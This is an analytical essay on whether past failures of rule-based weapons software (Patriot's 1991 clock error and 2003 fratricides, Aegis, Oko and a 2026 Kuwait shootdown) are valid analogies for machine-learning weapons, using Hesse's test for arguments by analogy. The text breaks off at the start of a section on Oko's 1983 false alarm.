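# Failures of Rule-Based Weapons Automation as Analogies for Machine-Learning Autonomy

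## Rule-based weapons, learned weapons and how to test an analogy

Armed forces have used software to help detect, identify and fire on targets since the Cold War, and some of that software has played a part in disasters. People who argue about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, keep returning to a few of these accidents. Most involved one of three systems: Aegis, an American naval air-defence system; Patriot, an American ground-based one; and Oko, a Soviet satellite network for detecting missile launches. Engineers wrote the decision logic of all three by hand. Militaries are now buying software whose behaviour comes from data instead, and commentators disagree about whether the old accidents are a good guide to it. Some think the lessons largely apply. Others think the new software is more dangerous than the old failures suggest, and still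 others think it is less dangerous or that the old failures have little bearing on it.

### What Aegis, Patriot and Oko do

The US Navy sent Aegis to sea in 1983 to protect its fleets against massed attacks by Soviet aircraft and anti-ship missiles. The ship's radar follows many objects at once, and the software keeps a track for each, which is a running record of its position, speed, identity and number. The crew can assess each track and order each shot themselves, or they can set conditions in advance and let the system fire on any track that meets them unless somebody intervenes. Between these extremes, the software influences the crew's decisions through what it displays and how it labels it. Aegis cruisers shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and one of the Navy's own fighters in December 2024, when USS Gettysburg fired on a misidentified F/A-18F over the Red Sea. The Aviationist's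 *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) covers the 2024 incident.

The US Army developed Patriot to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to shoot down ballistic missiles. A battery has a radar, launchers and a control van. Software in the van classifies each track by how it flies and by IFF (identification friend or foe), in which the battery sends a radio query and the aircraft's transponder replies. In automatic mode the software can also fire unless the operators veto it, so of the three systems, Patriot came closest to having software make the decision to kill. A Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile in 1991. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, both cases of fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

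Oko issued warnings but could not fire anything. Its satellites carried infrared sensors to detect the hot exhaust of missiles rising from American silos, and computers on the ground worked out whether a signal amounted to a launch. Duty officers then had to judge whether to believe the result, which made the false alarm of 1983 famous. People made the decision, but a wrong warning could still have had extremely serious consequences.

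### A rule and a classifier

A rule-based system makes decisions by following conditions and thresholds that engineers wrote. For example, software that tells ballistic missiles from aircraft might label a track a missile if the object is moving faster than 1,000 metres a second, is above 20 kilometres and is descending steeply towards the defended area. (These numbers are invented.) Engineers chose each number for a reason, and others can look it up. If the software mislabels an aircraft, an engineer can in principle replay the data and find the condition that caused the error.

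The alternative is to collect thousands of radar recordings, mark each one "missile" or "aircraft", and fit a model to them. About the simplest such model multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁ × speed + w₂ × altitude + w₃ × descent angle + b

A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights w and the constant b. It starts from arbitrary values, compares the model's scores with the correct labels, adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. The result is a learned system, software whose decisions come from a model fitted to data by machine learning. With three weights, an engineer could still tell roughly what the model responds to. But modern image and signal classifiers often take in raw sensor data and have millions of weights, none of which individually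 corresponds to anything an engineer would recognise.

The contrast between rule-based and learned weapons is not absolute. People still choose a learned system's training examples and set by hand the score, such as 0.9, above which it classifies an object as a missile. A rule-based program with thousands of interacting conditions can also be hard to understand.

Whether a system's logic was written or learned is also separate from how independently it acts. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018), Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar then at Yale, classifies weapons by their independence as inert, automated, semi-autonomous or autonomous. A landmine is automated because it goes off with no operator present, but in a predictable response to a preset trigger. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets independently, based on preprogrammed constraints and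 information it has gathered. That definition doesn't require machine learning. A Patriot battery in automatic mode arguably meets it with rules alone, while a learned classifier that only advises an officer does not.

Comparisons of the two kinds of software often use the terms opacity and brittleness. Opacity is the difficulty of saying why a system gave a particular output. It is the standard complaint about large learned models, for the reason just given about their weights. Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance outside the conditions for which engineers built or trained a system. Rules can be brittle too. The invented rule above will miss every missile that flies at 900 metres a second, in the same way each time.

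Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. Crootof mentions a case that happens to illustrate it without a computer. In the Second World War, Soviet trainers taught dogs to carry explosives under German tanks, but practised on their own diesel tanks, while German tanks ran on petrol. On the battlefield the dogs made for the tanks that smelled like the ones used in training, which were the Soviet ones.

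Software could follow the same pattern. A request from the US Missile Defense Agency, listed on HigherGov, a site that collects government contract notices, describes software that would establish a signature for individual objects through training in a controlled setting. It suggests training near an airport or a shipping lane, where cooperative craft are plentiful and public tracking websites provide the correct labels. This is a cheap and sensible source of labels, but it would fill the training set with airliners that broadcast their identity, which a hostile missile will not do.

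An adversarial input is one that an opponent has deliberately altered to make a model err. Distribution shift, by contrast, can happen by accident, through a change of season or theatre.

### Systems that mix the two

Much of the software now in development is hybrid, combining learned parts, such as a classifier, with hand-written rules. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, asked companies for AI tools that could turn scattered sensor data into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the unit said existing tools have difficulty separating objects flying close together, following emerging threats and keeping threat models current. It wants the new picture "fast enough to drive operational decisions". The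 unit is seeking tools for identification, an early stage of missile defence. The later stages would presumably still rely on interceptors, firing procedures and people with authority to launch, so a learned component would supply information to older systems without replacing them.

A Missile Defense Agency project shows in more detail how learned and rule-based software can be combined. The agency's Advanced Object Classification software helps early-warning radars work out which objects in a group are threats while a ballistic missile coasts through space, when an attacker can use countermeasures to confuse the defence. DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* reported in October 2025 that the software contains 37 algorithms and involves machine learning. Yet it requires no change to the radar hardware or to the format of the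 messages sent to the fire-control system, so the learned part's output has to fit a format that engineers defined for other software. For the next version, the agency also wants a classification database in a plain file that its own staff can reconfigure without recompiling the program or going back to the developer. This would let them react quickly to new threats. Editing such a file seems much closer to rewriting a rule than to retraining a model.

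Faults in a system like this could start in the learned classifier, in the hand-edited file, or at the boundary, if the fire-control software treats an uncertain score as a definite label. An accident from the rule-based era may therefore be highly relevant to one part of a new weapon and barely relevant to another.

### Hesse's test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out the standard form of an argument by analogy. A source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, and S has some further feature Q, so T also has Q or something like it. In an argument from an old accident to a new weapon, S is the old system, T is the new one and Q is a way of failing. The known similarities support the conclusion to some degree but never make it certain.

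In work published in 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse laid out arguments by analogy as a table, with one column for the source and one for the target. John Maynard Keynes had already supplied terms for the rows in 1921. Known similarities make up the positive analogy, and known differences make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that nobody has yet shown to be present or absent in the target.

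Counting the filled-in rows does not test an analogy, because a similarity can be real but irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody concludes that congruent line segments do, because the shared logical rules have nothing to do with why swans flock.

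Hesse therefore required that the shared features be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and that the differences not break that connection. Under her guideline, which the philosopher John Norton discusses in *The Material Theory of Induction*, an argument is weak or invalid if the known differences tend causally to prevent the predicted result. For example, heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid would, so scientists inferred that heat, like a fluid, is conserved. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat converts into work and so is not conserved. Because conservation was central to the fluid theory, this difference outweighed the resemblances, however many there were.

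Critics find Hesse's conditions too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning shared twelve properties with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory. He knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to metal points, which Hesse would require, but his prediction was correct. Hesse also ruled out essential differences without making clear what "essential" meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paul Bartha addresses these problems by starting with the connection within the source that the argument relies on, then asking whether any known difference undermines that particular connection. Norton doubts that any formal scheme can sort good analogies from bad, and holds that each one depends on facts about its own subject. This objection matters little for analogies with accidents,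 because the test serves only to identify which facts to look for.

To apply the test to a weapon, an analyst first establishes what caused the failure, then lists what the old and new systems share, how they differ, and what is unknown. For each difference, the analyst asks whether the same failure could still have happened.

Suppose an operator accepted a wrong label because he had four seconds to check it. If a learned classifier had produced the label instead of a rule, he would still have had four seconds, so the lesson still applies. Now suppose an engineer mistyped a speed threshold. A learned classifier has no such number to mistype, so that lesson does not carry over directly, though a similar one might, because somebody can mislabel the training data.

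Arguments by analogy usually give too little weight to what is unknown about the things being compared. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that the other planets might be inhabited, since they orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons, as the Earth does. The logician Susan Stebbing later found this "suggestive" because Reid claimed so little. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. Both reactions fit weapons software, much of which is secret. An old accident can justify checking a new system for the same fault, but it takes far more evidence to justify a forecast that the fault will occur.

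### Crootof on the limits of analogy

Crootof's doubts about analogies for autonomous weapons concern law, not accidents. She asks which existing body of rules should govern these machines, and shows that the choice of comparison determines the answer. A machine treated as a weapon is lawful as long as somebody can use it lawfully, but one treated as a combatant is illegal unless it can tell soldiers from civilians by itself, which she wrote in 2018 it could not be expected to do. She finds that both supporters and opponents of a ban switch between the two comparisons as it suits them. Comparisons with child soldiers and military animals work no better. She considers animals the best match in many ways, but there is almost no law about them to borrow.

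In her view, all these comparisons mislead, because the weapon analogy plays down the machine's capacity for independent action and the rest exaggerate it. They also limit which designs people consider. People who think of a "driverless car" picture a car with a steering wheel, and may never consider vehicles that work as connected nodes on a "smart highway". In the same way, people who picture a robot soldier may overlook a network of sensors, drones and central software in which no single component would count as an autonomous weapon.

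The first objection weakens arguments from accidents only to a limited extent. A lawyer has to decide what the whole machine is, but an accident investigator can borrow one causal mechanism from Patriot and ignore the rest. The second objection is stronger here, because someone reasoning from one battery with a crew in a van is unlikely to think of failures that arise between many linked systems. Crootof adds that an analogy that works now may not work later, and points to weapons that keep learning in the field, which none of the three Cold War systems did.

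### A worked example: Kuwait, March 2026

On the morning of March 2, 2026, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that the cause was under investigation. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) noted that early accounts took "air defenses" to mean surface-to-air missiles.

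The Wall Street Journal soon published a different account from three people familiar with the initial reports, who said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had launched three missiles and brought down all three aircraft. The military news site TWZ (2026) could not independently confirm this account but thought it fitted the evidence. One F-15E had lost its tail fins and spun down on fire, and everyone got out alive, which seemed more consistent with small air-to-air missiles fired from behind than with heavier surface-to-air missiles.

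*A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (New Lines Magazine, March 5, 2026) cited the Journal's report but set it aside in favour of what it called the general consensus, that a Kuwaiti Patriot was to blame. It argued that Patriot software should recognise friendly aircraft, that an F-15 does not resemble a ballistic missile on radar, and that IFF should have caught the error in any case. It concluded that the crew, the software or both had failed, and treated this as a warning because AI is spreading through the defence industry.

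The lesson rests on several similarities: a crowded sky, little time, friendly aircraft among hostile ones, and expensive electronics meant to tell them apart. Under Hesse's test, whether any of these matters depends on what caused the shootdown. If a Patriot battery fired because its software labelled an F-15 as a threat, the same mechanism could apply in other cases. Even then, the argument needs a further step, because Patriot's logic is hand-written and the article was about AI.

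If the fighter pilot fired, the case lacks the mechanism that the analogy depends on. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, described an unconfirmed but apparently genuine video that shows the two types of aircraft well within sight of each other. A former F/A-18 pilot told him that the pilot selects a short-range heat-seeking missile, the radar locks on to a target and cues the missile to it, and a "SHOOT" prompt appears once the target is within the missile's reach. The pilot then presses the trigger to launch the missile. On this account, the prompt concerns only range and aim, so the pilot had to identify the aircraft himself, and he apparently misidentified three in a row. The former pilot could imagine one accidental launch but not three, and wondered whether a ground controller had directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the target "and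 he's seen what he wanted to see".

That difference bears directly on the cause, so only a narrower lesson would carry over, that people see what they have been primed to see. This lesson may matter for operators who read labels off a screen, but it is not evidence about how a learned classifier behaves.

The most important entry in the table is still unknown. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported in September that data compiled by the US Congressional Research Service list the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire. That confirms the category of the loss but not its cause, on which CENTCOM does not appear to have published a finding by early December 2026. The evidence so far favours the explanation that the fighter pilot shot them down, so the lesson about AI rests on the less likely version. The lesson could still prove right if investigators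 found that a Patriot fired after all, or that faulty software gave the pilot a false identification.

In a similar, more recent case, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026. Two days later, CENTCOM said in a preliminary assessment that the pilot ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The full investigation is still under way, and CENTCOM has not said whether the mistake came from a person, a sensor or software.

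## How Patriot failed in 1991 and 2003

Investigators have published enough to trace most of Patriot's failures in 1991 and 2003 to a cause. In 1991, Patriot failed to stop an incoming missile. In 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, and in a third incident an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he mistook for an enemy one. The faults were quite different, and some lay outside the software.

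### The clock error at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an Army barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting Dhahran Air Base, never fired at it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress, examined the software down to individual machine instructions. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

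Patriot's designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. They also expected a battery to run for only a few hours before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries ran for days in one place and faced Scuds flying at about 3,750 miles an hour.

The software used a range gate to follow a Scud. After the radar detected an object that looked like a Scud, the computer calculated the region of sky where the object should appear next and ignored everything outside it. Finding the object inside that region confirmed that it was a Scud. The calculation used the object's velocity and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time would put the region in the wrong place.

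The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To get a time in seconds, the software multiplied the count by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form:

0.1 = 0.00011001100110011001100110011… in base 2

The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had room for only 24 bits. Cutting the fraction off after 23 binary places makes it too small by about 0.000000095, so the converted time lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every tick. After 100 hours:

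100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 ticks × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO calculated how far the range gate would move as this error grew:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shifts in the last column are somewhat larger than GAO's speed for a Scud implies. At 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres a second, a missile covers roughly 575 metres in 0.3433 seconds. A shift of 687 metres implies about 2,000 metres a second. GAO doesn't explain the discrepancy, but it doesn't affect the conclusion. Army officials said that Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half or more, which would happen after about 20 hours. Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours, so at either speed its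 timing error was about five times the size at which tracking would fail.

### A repair applied in only some places

In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), the computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out a puzzle in this account. To predict where a missile will be, the software needs the time between two radar pulses, not how long the battery has been running. Suppose two pulses are half a second apart and the software converts both times in the same faulty way. After 100 hours, each time is about 0.34 seconds too small, but subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. The remaining error is about half a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than a millimetre.

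Skeel later learned why the errors had not cancelled. Programmers had written the original software in assembly language some 20 years earlier. When the Army brought Patriot to the Gulf, programmers modified the software several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and one change added a subroutine that converted clock time more precisely. The program needed this subroutine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The software therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the full 0.3433-second error in the result.

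Skeel does not name his source, but his explanation accounts for GAO's figures, which the loss of precision alone cannot explain. The truncated fraction had been in the program for two decades and had apparently done no harm to tracking, because every calculation contained the same error. In his account, it became dangerous when somebody corrected only part of the program.

### Two weeks of warning

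Engineers might have found the fault sooner if American batteries had recorded their own performance. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders decided against attaching external ones because they feared these could shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use recorders and passed the data to the US Army.

On February 11 the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift in the range gate after eight hours of continuous running. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so Army officials could have calculated that it would reach 50 percent after about 20 hours, but they did not. They thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other crews were not running their batteries for eight hours or more at a time.

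Officials corrected the software and released the new version on February 16. On February 21 the project office told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming. It did not specify how long was too long, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Alpha Battery must have begun its final run that day or earlier, since it had been on for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived on February 25. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26. The Army attributed the delay to the need to arrange air and ground transport in wartime.

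A message telling crews to restart the system every few hours would have kept the error small without new software. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, whereas installing a new version meant shutting down for at least an hour or two.

The clock error explains why Alpha Battery did not fire, but the soldiers might have died even if it had. Skeel notes that experts had serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

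Patriots also fired at targets that did not exist in 1991. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* reports that in September 1992 an Army official linked this to electronic noise from other American systems. Radar interference seems to have contributed to a death in 2003.

### Automatic fire among friendly aircraft

By 2003 the Army was using Patriot's automatic mode, in which the software fires unless an operator stops it, against ballistic missiles. John Hawley describes how this happened in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the 2003 shootdowns. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the automatic firing logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot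 works lower down, where aircraft are common and objects are harder to tell apart. The Army at first advised crews not to use the automatic mode, but they needed it against Scuds in 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to handle every step. The Army came out of that war confident in the mode.

This mode was poorly suited to the airspace over Iraq in 2003. The Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The American and allied armies deployed about 60 Patriot units, many of which could detect the same aircraft, so the board estimated that there were millions of possible sightings.

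At these ratios, even very accurate software raises many false alarms. Suppose, to simplify, that Patriots assessed each flight only once and that the software had a hypothetical error rate of one aircraft in 10,000 mistaken for a missile. The crews would have seen about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of missile warnings would have been wrong. In a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby, the same software would produce hardly any false warnings, and trusting it would be much more sensible. The board thought the automatic operating method suited that kind of attack and was "a poor match" for the war that took place.

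### The Tornado

Just before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003 (March 22 in British time), a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, heading for the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired, and the Patriot missile killed both men in the aircraft instantly.

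According to the British inquiry (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004), the software recognised an anti-radiation missile by its flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. These criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the Tornado met them as it started to descend. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The exact thresholds are not public.

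The lack of a reply deserves a closer look, because the rule counted it as evidence of a missile. It is weak evidence. A missile does not answer an IFF query, but neither does a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or one that receives a query in the wrong code. Two things had gone wrong with IFF that night:

- The Tornado's transponder had a fault. Ground crew had checked its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the whole mission. The likeliest explanation was a power failure of a kind that might not trigger a warning in the cockpit.
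- The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may have made the codes harder to obtain.

A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown. The inquiry also held that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely. However, if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, loading those codes would not have saved this aircraft. The inquiry ruled out the possibility that the navigator had switched the IFF off, by accident or on purpose.

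The battery's equipment was in transit, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit, and it lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have led it to recognise the Tornado. The coalition's planners had not considered the positions of Patriot batteries when they wrote the procedures for aircraft returning to the base. A procedure existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the Tornado's crew could not follow it without knowing about the failure.

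The Patriot crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and did not focus on Iraqi weapons or on spotting false alarms. According to the inquiry, they had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts this time at less than 10 seconds. Neither account gives the basis for its figure. The disagreement matters because a crew with a minute could have waited and still fired in time, while one with a few seconds could do little except accept or reject the classification.

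American and British officials agreed on the facts but emphasised different ones. US Central Command said that a transponder failure had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more convincing because transponders sometimes fail, and a rule under which a failed transponder helps to get an aircraft classified as a missile would sooner or later have produced the same mistake.

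### The F-16

On March 24, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, as Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported at the time. The Defense Science Board says the battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

It is less clear what the Patriot was doing. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* described the radar lock as preparation for firing and said the pilot "averted disaster by firing first". StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) added that the battery's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortars and left the system on automatic. If so, nobody could have vetoed a launch. But StrategyPage gives no source for this, and a radar lock alone does not show that the software had labelled the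 F-16 as hostile, so only the pilot's mistake is well established.

### The F/A-18

On the night of April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back from a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq. A Patriot missile hit the aircraft and killed him.

For weeks, Patriot crews had been seeing missiles that did not exist. Robert Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, reported on this for a Dallas television station after travelling with the Patriot battalion later involved in the shootdown. Before the invasion, he watched soldiers in Kuwait prepare for an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" They had almost fired at a Navy F/A-18. The software sometimes labelled a real aircraft as a missile, but more often it displayed a missile track where there was nothing. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews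 could not practise recognising them.

The physicist Theodore Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, proposed that interference between Patriot radars could create a false target resembling a ballistic missile. A radar measures distance by timing how long its pulse takes to go out and come back. If a second Patriot radar is working nearby in the same mode, its pulses also bounce off the aircraft, and some reach the first radar slightly later than the first radar's own echo. The first radar processes the late echo as its own and registers a second object farther away. In Postol's example, a delay of a ten-thousandth of a second adds about 15 kilometres. The false target lies in the same direction as the aircraft, so the added distance also makes it appear higher. At certain distances and altitudes, its apparent height, speed and rate of descent closely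 match those of a ballistic missile.

Postol was guessing, as the title indicates. Hawley, who had access to the official inquiries, also attributes the false track in White's case to electromagnetic interference between radars, but he doesn't confirm the details of Postol's geometry.

Central Command's summary gives the sequence of events but doesn't explain the error. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. These reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. If Postol is right, the agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Two radars that interfere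 with each other can both show false missiles, so the reports that the crews treated as independent may have had a common cause.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders told batteries to put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which gave people time to recheck the target. When the missile track appeared, the tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the software had already found a target, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

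In the Post's account of Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which sounds like a deliberate decision. Riggs's sources said instead that an officer ordered the launchers made ready, which set off an automatic launch. Riggs's details need some caution because he relies on unnamed sources and describes the Tornado's label in two ways, neither of which matches the British inquiry. But Hawley, who worked from the official records, gives the same account of the order.

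Hawley's version also explains how a missile launched at a phantom hit a real aircraft. The newer Patriot interceptor, PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it approaches its target. This one searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. In his 2007 report, Hawley, like Central Command, had said that the aircraft itself was misclassified. The two descriptions may differ less than they seem to, since in Postol's theory the phantom is an echo of the aircraft.

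According to Riggs, the crew could have pressed a tab to see the target's speed and so tell whether it was an aircraft or a missile, but the missiles launched before anyone could check. About 100 miles to the south, the crew of another battery saw the label for White's flight leader change from unknown object to ballistic missile. That crew had more time. Its officers examined the flight data and held their fire despite orders to launch, and the flight leader survived.

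The units in Kuwait might have helped if they had known that a battery in Jordan had encountered false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told them. The U.S. Army's internal paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) lists this failure to share anomalies and notes that soldiers knew little about the data that set up a Patriot at start-up or how those data affected the battle. Investigators had trouble reconstructing the event because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

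The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and thought the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

After White's death the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a setting called Weapon Safe, which the Army added later. The setting requires an operator to consent explicitly before the system fires, so crews can ready the launchers without also authorising them to fire.

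### Nine, eleven or twelve engagements

The failure rate that writers often give for Patriot in 2003 depends on what they count. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* counts nine Iraqi ballistic missiles engaged and nine destroyed, and reports the friendly-fire incidents separately. The Defense Science Board counts eight of the same nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriots did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where those missiles were predicted to land.

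Hawley counts 11 engagements by American units, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft (the Tornado and the F/A-18), which gives a fratricide rate of 18 percent. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), a short notice about a *60 Minutes* report, says that Patriot attacked friendly targets three of the 12 times it was used, or 25 percent. The count reaches three only if it includes the F-16, although no Patriot fired at it.

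Hawley's 18 percent is the best estimate of how often a Patriot launch was a mistake. It is a poor measure of how often the software misclassified the aircraft it tracked. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, but Riggs's reporting suggests that there were also many false tracks at which crews did not fire.

### The cause of each failure

The Defense Science Board warned that there is often too little data to establish exactly what caused these incidents. Still, some causes are much better supported than others.

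| Failure | Main cause | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Arithmetic: the software mixed two conversions of clock time | Procedure: the warning gave no time limit, and the correction arrived a day late |
| Tornado, 2003 | Classification rule: the criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft | A faulty transponder; configuration (no Mode 1 codes); training; flight routes planned without regard to Patriot batteries |
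| F-16, 2003 | Identification: the pilot took the Patriot for an enemy battery | Not established; possibly an unattended battery on automatic |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Configuration: in automatic mode, readying a launcher caused it to fire | A false track, probably from radar interference; procedure (nobody shared earlier warnings); training |

Training appears as a contributing cause in both shootdowns because the crews had learned to trust the system. Hawley reported in 2007 that operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army neither fully corrected the problem nor taught operators about it. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. Better-trained crews would still have had to overcome a rule that was too broad in one case and a false track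 that two batteries had reported in the other.

At Dhahran, the computer did something its programmers had not intended. In the Tornado's case, the software correctly applied its criteria for identifying a missile, but engineers had chosen the wrong criteria. In White's case, interference probably produced a false target, and the automatic mode then responded to it as designed.

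## How Oko failed in 1983 and Aegis in 1988 and 2024

Reflected sunlight probably created five false missiles in Oko's computers in 1983, just as interference between friendly radars probably created the false missile that led to White's death in 2003. In the 1988 Aegis accident, by contrast, the ship's computers tracked an airliner correctly, but the crew described it wrongly. In the 2024 Aegis accident, the equipment for identifying friendly jets was faulty, and the sailors on duty did not know it.

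### How Oko looked for missiles

Soviet radars could detect American warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which would have given Soviet leaders about 15 minutes to decide what to do. Satellites could detect the missiles soon after launch and might extend the warning to 30 minutes, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. (Postol also proposed the radar-interference theory about Patriot.)

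Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, reports that each Oko satellite had an infrared sensor and a telescope with a mirror about 50 centimetres across. Smaller telescopes gave the operators a wider view as an extra check. The satellites sent their images directly to a ground station about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow.

The sensor could pick out a burning motor against space but not against the Earth, whose sunlit surface and clouds are also bright in infrared. The satellites therefore followed long elliptical orbits from which they saw the American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the planet, where a rising missile would soon appear against dark space. The shallow angle also meant that sunlight reflected from the ground had to pass through a lot of air to reach the satellite, and the air absorbed much of it.

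### The false alarm

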